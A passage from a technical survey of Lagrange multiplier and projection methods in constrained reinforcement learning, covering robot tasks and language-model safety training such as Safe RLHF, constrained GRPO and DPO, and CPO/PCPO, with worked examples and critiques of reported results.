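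Plain updates don't always oscillate either. *RAST-MoE-RL* (2025) trained a dispatcher for a ride-hailing service under a limit on service violations. In the run it plots, the multiplier rose from near zero and then stayed in a narrow band, even though demand changed over the day. The paper notes that each update could move the multiplier by at most its step size, because the violation measure lies between 0 and 1. That bound can't fully explain the stability, since the toy problem's updates are bounded too. The multiplier's starting value also matters. *CSPO* reports that a large initial multiplier often made policies too cautious, while a small one could prolong violations.

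Spoor and colleagues also ask whether violations during training should be the main concern, since a team could deploy the best policy from anywhere in the run. The team then has to measure the cost of each saved policy, because the run's average cost is a poor guide to the cost of any single one.

### Why the average can comply when the final policy doesn't

The formula for the accumulated multiplier can be turned around to bound the average violation. The cutoff at zero can only make λ larger than the sum, so

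average excess over T updates ≤ (λ_T − λ_0) / (αT).

If the multiplier stays below a fixed ceiling, the right-hand side shrinks towards zero as training continues. With α = 0.035, if the multiplier rises from zero to 7 over 1,000 updates, the average cost is at most 0.2 above the limit. This bound holds however much the cost varies. If the limit is 25, costs that alternate between 0 and 50 meet it on average, but if training stops on a 50, the final policy has twice the permitted cost.

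In the toy problem this happens even if each primal update finds the global minimum for the current multiplier. As with a fixed penalty, that minimum jumps from x = π/2 to x = 0 when the multiplier passes 1. The multiplier therefore hovers around 1, and the run spends half its time at each point. The average of sin x is then 0.5, which is the limit, but sin x is either 0 or 1 at every individual solution.

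The average objective is also 0.5, well below the 0.866 of the best feasible solution. No single x achieves that combination of cost and objective. The combination lies on the straight line that cuts across the bulge in the trade-off curve, and training reaches it only on average, by switching between the line's two ends.

A team could deploy the average by saving both solutions and choosing one at random for each episode. The mixture would satisfy a constraint on expected cost, but half of its episodes would have twice the allowed cost, which would violate most chance constraints. Averaging the parameters is worse. The midpoint between 0 and π/2 is π/4, where the cost is 0.707, so the averaged model exceeds the limit in every episode.

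Spoor and colleagues cite a proof that constrained Markov decision processes have no duality gap, which means that the best multiplier gives the correct value for the best achievable reward. This doesn't guarantee that the learned policy satisfies the constraint, because several policies may tie for best at that multiplier and some of them can violate it. A guarantee about the final policy, known as a last-iterate guarantee, needs something more, such as a regularizing term that breaks the ties.

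### A controller with a moving target

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, borrow a technique called active disturbance rejection control (ADRC). They trace some of the overshoot to the start of training, when the policy is far over the limit and the controller tries to close the whole gap at once. Their target starts at the policy's current cost and slides smoothly down to the limit:

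r(t) = d + (y₀ − d)e^(−ct) + (s₀ + c(y₀ − d))t e^(−ct),

where d is the limit, y₀ and s₀ are the initial cost and its rate of change, and c sets how quickly the target tightens. The target deliberately permits violations early on so that there will be fewer later.

The controller also has an observer, a running estimate of everything that moves the cost apart from the multiplier, such as noise and changes in the policy. The multiplier responds to the gap between cost and target, to the rate at which that gap is changing, and to the observer's estimate. Substituting the observer's formula into the update gives

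λ = (k_p + ωk_d)(y − r) + (k_d + ω)(ẏ − ṙ) + ωk_p ∫(y − r)dt − r̈,

where y is the current cost and ω sets how fast the observer adapts. Zhang and colleagues present PID control as a special case of their method. The formula can also be read the other way: once r has reached the limit, what remains is a PID controller whose three gains depend on k_p, k_d and ω. The new parts are the moving target and a rule that sets ω from estimates made during training.

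Both parts helped. With PPO on a task where a simulated racing car drives to a goal, the cost was over the limit for 33% of training with the full method, 65% without the moving target and 54% without the observer setting. The figures for PID control and the plain update were 79% and 84%. In a larger comparison on the same task, the gain depended heavily on the underlying algorithm:

| Base algorithm | Over limit, plain | Over limit, PID | Over limit, ADRC | Average cost, ADRC (limit 25) |
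|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 80.9% | 72.3% | 47.1% | 30.1 |
| TRPO | 64.3% | 49.3% | 34.0% | 22.0 |
| DDPG | 71.4% | 72.1% | 68.4% | 39.4 |
| TD3 | 75.3% | 73.3% | 71.2% | 39.7 |

Like its successor PPO, TRPO limits how far the policy can move in one update. DDPG and TD3 don't, and they reuse experience stored from older policies. The ADRC analysis assumes bounded policy updates, which may explain why the controller hardly helped DDPG and TD3 here. But on another task, pushing a box, the controller cut TD3's rate from 81% to 41%, so the base algorithm doesn't fully explain the results. Three of the four ADRC averages are also above the limit, and the averaging guarantee is little help in a run that ends before the bound becomes tight.

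One weakness of the comparison with PID control is that, for PPO and TRPO, Zhang and colleagues used the same default PID gains on every task, although Spoor and colleagues had found that PID control needs careful tuning. ADRC is also sensitive to tuning. Changing k_p from 0.01 to 1 raised PPO's violation rate from 20% to 70%, although even the worst setting beat both baselines. The stability proofs apply to a simplified model in which the multiplier acts directly on the acceleration of the cost. Zhang and colleagues say they don't claim safety in every episode or global convergence for the policy.

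### A separate multiplier for every state

A single multiplier applies the same weight everywhere. A car needs a heavy penalty next to a pedestrian and almost none on an empty road, and a weight in between can make it too cautious on the empty road and dangerous near the pedestrian. If the constraint must hold from every state, each state needs its own multiplier. There are usually infinitely many states, so researchers train a neural network to output a multiplier λ(s) for each state s.

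Using a network to set the multiplier for each state makes the oscillation worse, according to Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*. Networks generalize, so raising the multiplier at a hazard also raises it in safe states nearby. The policy also visits different states as it changes, so the network can lose the penalty it learned for a hazard that the policy no longer visits but that is still dangerous.

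Their method, ALaM, adds a squared penalty to the policy's objective and changes how the network learns. Standard methods adjust the network's weights directly by gradient ascent on the violations. ALaM first calculates the value that each multiplier should have,

target(s) = max(0, λ(s) + ρF(s)),

where F(s) is the expected future cost from state s, and then trains the network to match these targets. The penalty weight ρ grows by 1% whenever the overall violation is too large, up to a maximum of 5.

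The first matching step moves the weights in the same direction as gradient ascent, at least where the targets are positive. The difference comes from the later steps (ALaM takes five per cycle), provided the targets stay fixed. If the first step also raised the multiplier in a safe state, the multiplier there is now above its target, and the next steps lower it.

Across eight simulated robot tasks with five runs each, ALaM had the best overall balance of reward and cost. Both the single multiplier and the ordinary multiplier network oscillated heavily. PID control and an augmented Lagrangian with a single multiplier were steadier but often earned less reward. When the researchers kept the squared penalty but trained the network by gradient ascent again, the oscillations grew, so the squared penalty alone doesn't explain the improvement.

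ALaM's convergence theorem assumes that the reward is concave and the cost convex in the policy, that the network can represent the multipliers exactly, and that each policy update finds the true minimum. The toy problem breaks the convexity assumption. The experiments also relaxed the constraint, because a strict limit of zero could make policies too cautious. By default, they allowed an expected future cost of 0.1 from each state, while the theory allows none.

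### All-or-nothing multipliers

So far the multiplier has moved in small steps. Solving for the best multiplier outright after each policy update can make it jump from one extreme to the other, because L is linear in λ. With the policy held fixed at an average cost c, the dual problem is to minimize λ(d − c) over multipliers between 0 and some cap. A straight line has its minimum at one end, so the answer is 0 if c is below the limit d and the cap if c is above it. With a limit of 25 and a cap of 10, a change in cost from 24.9 to 25.1 would move the multiplier from 0 to 10. Control engineers call this bang-bang switching, and it occurs even if the cost measurements are perfect.

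Adding λ²/(2β) to the dual problem makes its objective quadratic in λ instead of linear. The best multiplier is then β(c − d) when the cost c is over the limit d and zero otherwise, so it rises gradually but still has no effect until the policy has violated the constraint.

Yu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, wanted a smooth response that could start earlier. They keep the squared term and choose λ to minimize

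τ log E[exp((R − λC)/τ)] + λ(d − c) + λ²/(2β),

where R and C are the reward and cost of an individual episode. The logarithmic term brings in a second average cost, m, which gives more weight to episodes with high reward after the penalty. The multiplier becomes positive when c + m exceeds d, with m calculated at λ = 0. If every episode had the same cost, m would equal c, and the penalty would start at half the limit. With their default β of 0.1 and a limit of 25, the multiplier would be zero up to a cost of 12.5, 1.5 at a cost of 20 and 2.5 at the limit.

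The theory covers small problems with a separate entry for every state. Convergence requires that the policy and the multiplier not respond too strongly to each other, which favours a small β, but the bound on the remaining violation gets looser as β shrinks. The method recovers the exact constrained optimum only if β equals a particular ratio that involves the correct multiplier, so choosing β is a milder version of the problem of choosing a penalty weight. The choice mattered less in practice. For β from 0.1 to infinity, the final average cost stayed below 25 and the reward varied by less than 4%.

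Yu and colleagues logged both multipliers while training two simulated walking robots with a cost limit of 25. The four-legged robot was over the limit in 38.7% of updates with the plain method and 6.7% with the new one. For the two-legged robot, the rates were 41.7% and 13.0%. The four-legged robot's final reward was almost the same under both methods, at about 3,200.

The plain method's multiplier shows no bang-bang switching in those logs, and its problem looks more like slowness. It moved by an average of only 0.0075 per update on the four-legged robot, compared with 0.0865 for the new method's multiplier. Yu and colleagues also tested a smooth response that always started at half the limit, with β adjusted to give the same slope when all episodes cost the same. It was over the limit in 24.8% of updates on that robot, so starting early and responding smoothly produced only part of the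 gain. The rest came from letting the starting point shift with the measured costs.

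## Lagrange multipliers in language model training

In most simulated robot tasks, a programmer writes the cost function. Language model developers usually have to learn the cost from human judgements, and they measure it by generating and scoring new answers throughout training. They also tend to keep a KL term in the objective, which makes some constrained problems easier to solve.

### Safe RLHF

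*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) brought multiplier methods into training from human feedback. Annotators first labelled each answer safe or unsafe, counting it as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. They then ranked pairs of answers to the same prompt, separately for helpfulness and for harmlessness.

The helpfulness rankings trained a reward model. The harmlessness rankings and the safety labels together trained a cost model, which learned to score unsafe answers above zero and safe ones below it. Rankings determine only the differences between scores, so without the labels, a limit such as "cost at most 0" would have no fixed meaning.

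Dai and colleagues wanted every answer to every prompt to have a cost of at most 0. Because reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that, they limited the average cost instead, which lets very safe answers offset unsafe ones. The limit was 0 in the first round of training and −3 in the next two.

At each step, the current model answers a batch of prompts, both scorers rate the answers, and PPO updates the model to increase

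(R − λC) / (1 + λ),

where R and C are an answer's reward and cost. Dividing by 1 + λ stops a large multiplier from inflating the updates. Half of the KL penalty goes into the reward and half into the cost, so its weight after the division doesn't depend on λ. The dual update then changes the logarithm of the multiplier:

ln λ ← ln λ + αλ(C̄ − d),

where C̄ is a moving average of recent costs and d is the limit.

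Updating the logarithm of the multiplier keeps the multiplier positive without a cutoff, but it also makes a small multiplier change slowly. With α = 0.04 and an average cost 5 above the limit, one update raises a multiplier of 1 to 1.22 but a multiplier of 0.1 only to 0.102. If the multiplier has shrunk during a long safe period, the penalty will return slowly.

Over three rounds, the share of harmful answers on the evaluation prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, and human raters also found the final model more helpful than the original. Each round used new preference data and newly trained scorers, and from the second round researchers added prompts designed to break the model. The improvement therefore reflects the whole pipeline, and how much of it came from the multiplier is unknown.

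A comparison with seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100 better isolates the multiplier's effect. According to GPT-4's judgements, weights of 0.5 or less and of 5 or more improved performance on one goal but worsened it on the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better, but not as well as the trained multiplier.

Pandit and colleagues later found the opposite, that a fixed penalty beat the multiplier. But their fixed penalty applied only to the excess over the limit, while Dai and colleagues used the weighted sum R − νC, which keeps rewarding extra safety after the model has met the limit. That formula also lacks the division by one plus the weight, so at a weight of 100 the KL penalty is tiny compared with the weighted sum. The two groups also got different results with safety classifiers. Using a classifier's output as the cost gave Dai and colleagues much smaller gains in harmlessness, whereas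 Pandit and colleagues got safer answers with a classifier than with the Safe RLHF cost model.

### Optimistic updates

Developers deploy the final model of a run, but for plain primal and dual updates the standard guarantee covers only the average over the run. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) adds a prediction to each update. The model and the multiplier each make a provisional move based on the previous step. Each then returns to where it was and makes its real move using the other's provisional value. The multiplier therefore responds to the model's predicted constraint violation, and the model responds to the predicted penalty.

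In their language model experiment, they left the PPO update alone and changed only the dual update, replacing its current gradient g_t with

2g_t − g_{t−1} = g_t + (g_t − g_{t−1}).

The extra term makes the multiplier rise faster when the violation is growing. Summed over a whole run, the differences in brackets cancel to leave only the latest gradient, which is added to the accumulated gradient. The update is therefore a proportional-integral controller with equal gains, acting on the logarithm of the multiplier.

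The new part is the theorem that the distance from the final model and multiplier to the optimum shrinks by at least a constant factor per step. It assumes that some policy meets every constraint with some margin, that rewards are bounded, that the reference model gives every possible answer at least some minimum probability, and that each update finds the exact best distribution over answers.

Training a neural network can't satisfy the last assumption, so for networks the theorem guarantees convergence only to a neighbourhood of the optimum. If the optimum is on the constraint boundary, part of that neighbourhood is infeasible. The neighbourhood's size depends on the errors in each update and on the minimum probability. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁵⁰ possible answers of 100 tokens, so the minimum probability can't exceed about 10⁻⁴⁵⁰.

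Li and colleagues first tested the method on a problem with one prompt and two answers. One answer earns a reward of 1, but the model is allowed to give it at most 30% of the time. The rate settled at 30% with optimistic updates but kept oscillating with plain updates that used the same step sizes.

Li and colleagues then trained a model with 7 billion parameters, using the Safe RLHF scorers. The optimistic version satisfied the safety constraint, and the plain version was less safe and had a lower reward. But they deliberately chose step sizes that would make the plain method unstable. They used a step size of 0.5 for the multiplier, compared with 0.01 to 0.04 in Safe RLHF, and a learning rate for the model about five times as high as Safe RLHF's. The experiment shows that optimistic updates tolerate large steps better, but not whether they help at ordinary settings.

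### How GRPO's normalization distorts the multipliers

When GRPO scores an answer, it divides by the standard deviation of the answer's group. Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026) show in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* that this division can distort the multipliers. They set each cost to 1 if an answer breaks a rule and 0 otherwise, so a limit of 0.01 allows violations in up to 1% of cases. The weights on the reward and the constraints always add up to one.

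The obvious way to use multipliers with GRPO is to compute S = λ_R·R − Σ λ_k·C_k for each answer and then normalize S. (Here λ_R is the weight on the reward, and the sum runs over the constraints.) The standard deviation of S then divides every term. Measured in standard deviations of its own signal, each signal j has an effective weight of

λ_j σ_j / σ_S,

where σ_j is the signal's standard deviation within the group and σ_S is that of the combined score. Since σ_S depends on all the multipliers, changing one of them changes every effective weight.

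Suppose a model gives four answers to one prompt:

| Answer | Helpfulness | Harmful | Wrong format |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The standard deviation is 2 for helpfulness and 0.5 for each cost. If all three weights are 1, the combined scores are 2, 4, −1 and −1, with a standard deviation of 2.12. If the weight on harm rises to 8, the standard deviation becomes 4.5. (These weights don't add up to one, which keeps the effect of the denominator separate from the effect of sharing out a fixed total.)

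| Signal | Combine first, harm weight 1 | Combine first, harm weight 8 | Normalize first, harm weight 1 | Normalize first, harm weight 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.94 | 0.44 | 1 | 1 |
| Harm | 0.24 | 0.89 | 1 | 8 |
| Format | 0.24 | 0.11 | 1 | 1 |

When the signals are combined before they are normalized, multiplying the harm weight by eight raises its effective weight less than fourfold, and the effective weights of helpfulness and format fall by more than half. Girgis and colleagues propose normalizing each signal separately and then applying the multipliers, so that each effective weight equals its multiplier. The order can also reverse the direction of an update. With all weights at 1, answer A scores +0.47 if the signals are combined first, so training makes it more likely even though it breaks both rules. If the signals are normalized first, it scores −1, so training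 makes it less likely.

Within one group, the shared denominator leaves the ratio of helpfulness to format unchanged. Differences between groups cause a larger distortion. Suppose the answers to another prompt are all equally helpful and correctly formatted, but some are harmful. Only harm varies, so σ_S equals λ times the standard deviation of harm, and the multiplier λ cancels out. The effective weight on harm is then 1, whether λ is 8 or 0.01. If only helpfulness varies, its effective weight is also 1, however heavily the developer has weighted safety.

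Normalizing first doesn't exactly preserve the original Lagrangian, as Girgis and colleagues acknowledge, because it weighs rewards and costs in standard deviations instead of their raw units. It also amplifies rare violations. A single violation in a group of eight answers is 2.65 standard deviations above the group's average. In either order, a constraint provides no signal in a group where every answer complies or every answer violates it. If violations occur 1% of the time, about 92% of groups of eight contain none.

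*AP-GRPO* (2026), which trains a model to reconstruct impaired speech, also normalizes the reward and the constraint signal separately before applying an adaptive multiplier. According to its theorem, the resulting method approximates a primal-dual method, with errors from sampling, clipping and incomplete optimization.

### Results in a gridworld, driving and mathematics

Girgis and colleagues first compared combining the signals before and after normalization on a 10-by-10 grid. An agent had to reach a goal while avoiding lava, which covered a fifth of the squares, and keeping its battery above 10%. The limit on each constraint's violation rate was 1%. When the signals were combined first, both violation rates dropped to nearly zero early in training and stayed there, even though the multipliers were small. When the signals were normalized first, the rates rose towards their limits as the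 multipliers adjusted, and training varied less across five random seeds.

Combining the signals before normalizing them therefore produced compliance with a wider margin than the limits required. A likely reason is that the multiplier cancels, because once most attempts in a group reach the goal, lava and battery costs account for most of the remaining variation. A test with fixed weights fits this explanation. With the signals combined first, a lava weight of just 0.01 reduced lava visits almost to their minimum, whereas with separate normalization the visits fell gradually as the weight increased.

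The second experiment tested a vision-language model with 3 billion parameters on NAVSIM-v2, a driving benchmark. Each scene's score is a weighted average of qualities such as progress and comfort, multiplied by four pass-or-fail checks: no at-fault collisions, staying in the drivable area, driving in the right direction and obeying traffic lights. Failing any check sets the score to zero. The constrained methods required 99% compliance with the first three checks; the model almost always obeyed traffic lights anyway. The model plans from ordinary scenes in Stage 1, then has to recover from a wrong starting position or heading in Stage 2.

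| Method | Drivable-area compliance, Stage 1 | Overall score, Stage 1 | Overall score, Stage 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model before reinforcement learning | 0.789 | 0.651 | 0.444 |
| GRPO, equal fixed weights, combine first | 0.625 | 0.445 | 0.347 |
| GRPO, equal fixed weights, normalize first | 0.661 | 0.490 | 0.370 |
| GRPO, tuned fixed weights, combine first | 0.643 | 0.463 | 0.350 |
| GRPO, tuned fixed weights, normalize first | 0.765 | 0.623 | 0.385 |
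| GRPO, all-or-nothing reward | 0.800 | 0.612 | 0.381 |
| PPO, all-or-nothing reward | 0.731 | 0.589 | 0.415 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.891 | 0.737 | 0.536 |
| Constrained GRPO, combine first | 0.887 | 0.743 | 0.436 |
| Constrained GRPO, normalize first | 0.928 | 0.774 | 0.516 |

Every fixed weighting made the model worse overall than before reinforcement learning. The tuned weights put 0.8 on the drivable area and only 0.05 on the average that includes progress. Even so, combining the rewards before normalizing them reduced drivable-area compliance and increased progress. When every plan in a group passes all the checks, only that average varies, so normalization gives it full weight. Training on the overall score itself, an all-or-nothing reward, also lowered that score. Girgis and colleagues attribute this to the lost learning signal, since a plan that fails one check scores the same as one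 that fails them all.

Constrained GRPO with separate normalization had the best overall score in Stage 1, but its drivable-area compliance was 0.928 against a target of 0.99, about seven times as many violations as the limit allowed. It also missed the collision target, at 0.957, and narrowly missed the direction target, at 0.989. In Stage 2, drivable-area compliance was only 0.830.

The collision target may have been too strict for these scenes, because even a rule-based planner with privileged information reached only 0.944 in Stage 1. But that planner scored 0.988 on the drivable area, so the model had room to improve there. Only the normalize-first version reached the drivable-area target during training, even though the combine-first version's multiplier was close to the maximum of 1.

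PPO-Lagrangian had the best overall score in Stage 2 and fewer collisions than Constrained GRPO in both stages, but it made less progress and needed a second 3-billion-parameter model as its value network. The table has one number per method and no error bars, so the gap between 0.516 and 0.536 may not mean much.

In the third experiment, models solved grade-school mathematics problems from GSM8K. The reward favoured short answers, while correctness, format and integer answers were constraints. The limits were 99% for format and integers, and the limit for correctness depended on model size. GDPO, the comparison method without multipliers, also normalizes its rewards separately.

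| Model size | Required correctness | PPO-Lagrangian | GDPO | Constrained GRPO, combine first | Constrained GRPO, normalize first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 75% | 60.4% | 62.9% | 64.0% | 71.2% |
| 3B | 90% | 64.2% | 77.0% | 75.1% | 80.2% |
| 7B | 95% | 89.1% | 76.8% | 73.1% | 88.7% |

Normalizing first gave more correct answers than combining first at every model size. With combining first, the 7B model's answers averaged 120 tokens, compared with 257 for normalizing first, and it was wrong more than twice as often. When every answer in a group is correct and well formatted, only length varies, so combining first gives the preference for short answers full weight.

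No method met its correctness limit on the test questions. Girgis and colleagues report that the limits held on the training set and describe the change on new questions as small. That description fits poorly for the combine-first 7B model, which fell short of its limit by 22 percentage points. The normalize-first version fell short by between 4 and 10 points.

The smaller models had lower correctness limits because an unreachable limit can stall training. The multiplier for such a limit keeps growing, and since the weights add up to one, this reduces the weight on the reward and on the constraints that the model could still satisfy.

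### Preference pairs and multipliers chosen in advance

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of answers without reinforcement learning. It raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the other one, and its loss discourages the model from moving far from the reference model. In *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Zheng and Sun (2024) add a Lagrange multiplier, λ. They score both answers in each pair by reward minus λ times cost, randomly choose which to label as preferred, with better odds for the higher score, and run DPO on the relabelled pairs. They then measure the resulting model's average cost, adjust λ and repeat, so each update to λ requires another DPO run.

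With a cost limit of 0 and a multiplier of 0.4, Liu and colleagues' method gave an average cost of −0.58 and a reward of 4.26. Plain DPO gave a higher reward of 6.16, but its average cost was 12.45. The first-round Safe RLHF model had a cost of −11.64 and a reward of 0.39. Liu and colleagues conclude that their method earns much more reward than Safe RLHF under the same constraint, but they trained from a newer base model. The Safe RLHF model was also far below the cost limit, so at least part of its lower reward came from being more cautious than the limit required.

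Because DPO's training pairs are fixed, a constraint can apply to each example instead of to the average. *Every Sample Counts* (2026) gives every example its own multiplier. In one of its problems, the preferred answer must be more probable than the rejected ones by a set margin for essentially every example.

The KL term makes it possible to find the multiplier before training. If the model could represent any distribution over answers, the best one for a given multiplier would be

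π_λ(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp((r(x, y) − λc(x, y)) / β),

where π_ref is the reference model, r and c are the reward and cost of answer y to prompt x, and β is the weight on the KL term. Suppose the reference model gives a harmful answer with a reward of 1 half the time and a harmless answer with a reward of 0 otherwise. With β = 0.5, the odds of a harmful answer are exp((1 − λ)/0.5) to 1. A limit of 10% requires odds of 1 to 9, so λ = 1 + 0.5 ln 9, or about 2.10.

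A fixed weight works here, unlike in the toy problem, because the KL term makes the harm rate fall smoothly as the weight rises, from 50% at λ = 1 to 10% at λ = 2.10 and about 2% at λ = 3.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) applied this formula to real models in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*. They sampled 128 answers to each of 1,000 prompts from the reference model, scored them, and calculated the multiplier for each of eight required improvements in safety. Each calculation is a convex problem with one variable per constraint, and the same samples can be used for every required improvement. They then trained one model per multiplier, with a DPO loss on relabelled pairs. The measured safety improvements were close to the predictions, and the models nearly satisfied their constraints.

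However, nothing corrects the multiplier if training turns out differently from what the formula predicts. A real network can't represent every distribution, and Li and colleagues criticize the method for relying on an optimum that a network may not reach. *ConstrainedSQL* (2025), which uses GRPO and multipliers to train models to write database queries, proves that the gap between the constrained problem and its multiplier version depends mainly on how closely the model family can approximate an arbitrary policy.

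With fewer than about 100 answers per prompt, the calculated multiplier tended to be too high, especially for strict limits. One likely reason is that small samples miss the rare, very safe answers that a strict limit relies on. The number of prompts mattered less, and about 600 were enough for moderate limits. In the theory of Huang and colleagues, the shortfall in true safety can grow in proportion to the safety scorer's error. A variant that replaces the separate scorers with the probabilities of models trained for helpfulness and for safety did slightly worse.

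### Multipliers at inference time

The same calculation can steer a model without training it. In *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) sample answers to a small set of calibration prompts and search for the multiplier at which the average cost of π_λ equals the limit. Average cost never rises as the multiplier increases, so a binary search is enough. They then use reward minus λ times cost to choose among several complete answers or to guide the choice of each token.

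They overstate their result when they say that using the multiplier to choose among complete answers solves the original problem with its limit on average cost. Picking the best of N answers is not the same as sampling from π_λ. In the example above, any multiplier greater than 1 ranks the harmless answer first, so the result is harmful only if all N samples are. That happens 25% of the time with two samples and 0.4% with eight, while sampling from π_λ gives a harmful answer 10% of the time. In their experiments, however, the calibrated multiplier did end up close to the constraint boundary for models from two families. Smaller multipliers broke the limit, and larger ones reduced helpfulness unnecessarily.

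The formula is presented only as a heuristic for token-by-token guidance, because it applies to complete answers. Deriving exact next-token probabilities from it would require summing over every possible continuation. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) instead treats each partial answer as a constrained problem with its own best multiplier, but searching iteratively for that multiplier during generation takes too much computation.

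Safe RLHF had the best balance of helpfulness and harmlessness in the comparison by Chittepu and colleagues. Choosing among complete answers was the best of the methods that leave the model unchanged. But when GPT-4o-mini judged the chosen answers, changing the multiplier, even to zero, made little difference. Chittepu and colleagues point out that GPT-4o-mini's helpfulness and harmlessness ratings had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the learned scorers, so it may not separate the two qualities well enough to detect a trade-off. However, the learned scorers come from the Safe RLHF project and may give higher scores to methods built on similar scorers.

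A multiplier calibrated in advance also can't adapt if users send more dangerous prompts than the calibration set contained. Chittepu and colleagues suggest recalculating it on random resamples of the calibration prompts and deploying one of the higher values, but they don't analyze how much protection this gives.

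## Projecting updates back inside the limit

The standard multiplier update responds to violations after they happen, whereas projection methods correct a proposed change before making it. The change can be to a finished solution, a single action or the model's parameters during training.

Projecting a solution is easy in the toy problem, where sin x may not exceed 0.5, because any x between π/6 and π/2 becomes π/6. For a neural network, nobody can write down which parameter values keep the harm rate under 10%, so developers project onto a simpler set that they hope will approximate the real one. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) describes one such method, SafeLoRA, which works after fine-tuning. It defines a safety subspace from the difference in weights between an aligned model and its unaligned version. If the fine-tuned weight change differs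 too much from its projection onto that subspace, SafeLoRA uses the projection instead.

Action projection happens while the system is running. Engineers often use a control barrier function h, which measures how far the system is from danger. *AegisFlow* (2026) uses one to define the safe actions in each state, which are in effect those that don't let h fall too fast. The permitted rate shrinks to zero at the edge of the safe set. Suppose h is a car's distance from a wall in metres, and the car may approach at no more than h/2 metres per second. At 10 metres it may go 5 metres per second, and at 2 metres only 1. If the policy outputs 8 metres per second at a distance of 10 metres, the filter substitutes 5. This doesn't change the policy, so the filter must stay in place after training.

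Projecting a training update changes what the system learns, so the finished model doesn't need a filter.

### Constrained Policy Optimization

Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, built the limit into each step of a policy gradient method. Their algorithm, CPO, chooses the parameter update Δ that solves

maximize a·Δ subject to J_c + b·Δ ≤ d and ½ΔᵀHΔ ≤ δ.

Here a and b are the gradients of the expected reward and cost, J_c is the current policy's cost and d is the limit. The matrix H describes how quickly the KL divergence from the current policy grows as the parameters move. The last condition therefore keeps the new policy in a small neighbourhood of the current one, called the trust region.

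CPO estimates both gradients from the old policy's behaviour and uses them to approximate curved functions with straight lines. These approximations are accurate only near the old policy, which is one reason for the trust region. After solving the problem, CPO shortens the step if necessary until its sample estimates satisfy the constraints. The solution includes a Lagrange multiplier for the cost, but CPO calculates it from scratch at every update, so it doesn't accumulate over time.

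Sometimes no update within the trust region can meet the cost limit. Within that region, the estimated cost can fall by at most √(2δ bᵀH⁻¹b). If the policy is over the limit by more than that, CPO leaves the reward out of the update and takes a recovery step in the direction that lowers the cost fastest.

The theory bounds the cost of the next policy by

d + √(2δ)·γM / (1 − γ)²,

where γ is the discount factor and M is the most that the new policy's choice of action changes the expected future cost in any one state. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.0001, the permitted excess is 140M. If each unsafe step costs 1, the total discounted cost can't exceed 100 anyway, so the bound is useful only when M is well below 0.7. *Constrained Policy Optimization* also contains an update that provably never breaks the limit, but its steps would be too small in practice, and the algorithm that Achiam and colleagues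 ran is an approximation to it. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) accordingly describes CPO as bounding the size of the worst violation, which is weaker than preventing one.

CPO did better in experiments than the bound guarantees. Simulated robots earned reward for running in a wide circle while having to stay inside a narrower safe area, or for collecting apples while having to avoid bombs. CPO brought the cost almost directly to the limit and kept it there, while a multiplier method with the same trust region often corrected too much or too little. Starting the multiplier at 1,000 kept the simplest robot within the limit but could substantially reduce its reward. In one task, a four-legged robot trained with a fixed penalty weight of 1 incurred enormous costs, and with a weight of 5 it never learned to earn any reward.

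Most of those runs included a safety margin. Achiam and colleagues trained a model to estimate the probability of entering an unsafe state soon, added that estimate to the cost, and constrained the total. The margin almost completely offset the approximation errors, though CPO nearly met the true limit without it.

### Projecting after the reward step

*Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization* (PCPO; Yang, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2020) splits each update into two steps. PCPO first takes the best step for reward within the trust region, ignoring the cost. It then moves to the nearest point that satisfies the linearized constraint. The second step has no size limit, so an update always exists (unless the cost gradient is zero), and PCPO doesn't need a separate recovery step.

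In the toy problem, PCPO gets back inside the limit in fewer updates than CPO, but it overshoots. Suppose training starts at x = 1.2, where sin x is 0.93, and the trust region allows steps of up to 0.05. CPO takes 13 recovery steps, and its 14th update lands just inside the limit. PCPO gets inside in one update, but it lands at x = 0.008, where the objective is nearly at its worst. The slope of sin x is much gentler at 1.2 than near the boundary, so a straight line drawn with that slope overstates how far x has to move. This risk also appears in the theory, where PCPO's bound on the next policy's cost gets looser as the current violation grows.

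Yang and colleagues report that PCPO averaged 3.5 times fewer violations and about 15% more reward than the best earlier methods across four tasks, two with simulated robots and two in traffic control. At the same level of reward, PCPO had 66 times less violation than CPO in one of the robot tasks and 15 times less in another. They used a very small step size, δ = 0.0001, for every method. That keeps PCPO's linearization accurate but slows CPO's recovery, so the comparison probably favours PCPO.

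PCPO can define "nearest" by KL divergence or by ordinary distance between parameters, and the choice also affects where training ends. With ordinary distance, the reward step and the projection use different measures, so they can cancel at a point on the boundary that isn't the constrained optimum. At the optimum, the reward gradient a is a multiple of the cost gradient b, but the two-step update can stop where H⁻¹a is a multiple of b instead. In the experiments, ordinary distance gave better compliance and KL divergence gave steadier reward.

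C-TRPO, a later successor, reshapes the trust region instead. According to *CSPO*, it measures the distance between policies with a divergence that includes the constraint, which makes updates near the boundary conservative. If the policy is already unsafe, C-TRPO switches to lowering the cost within an ordinary KL trust region.

### The nearest safe direction

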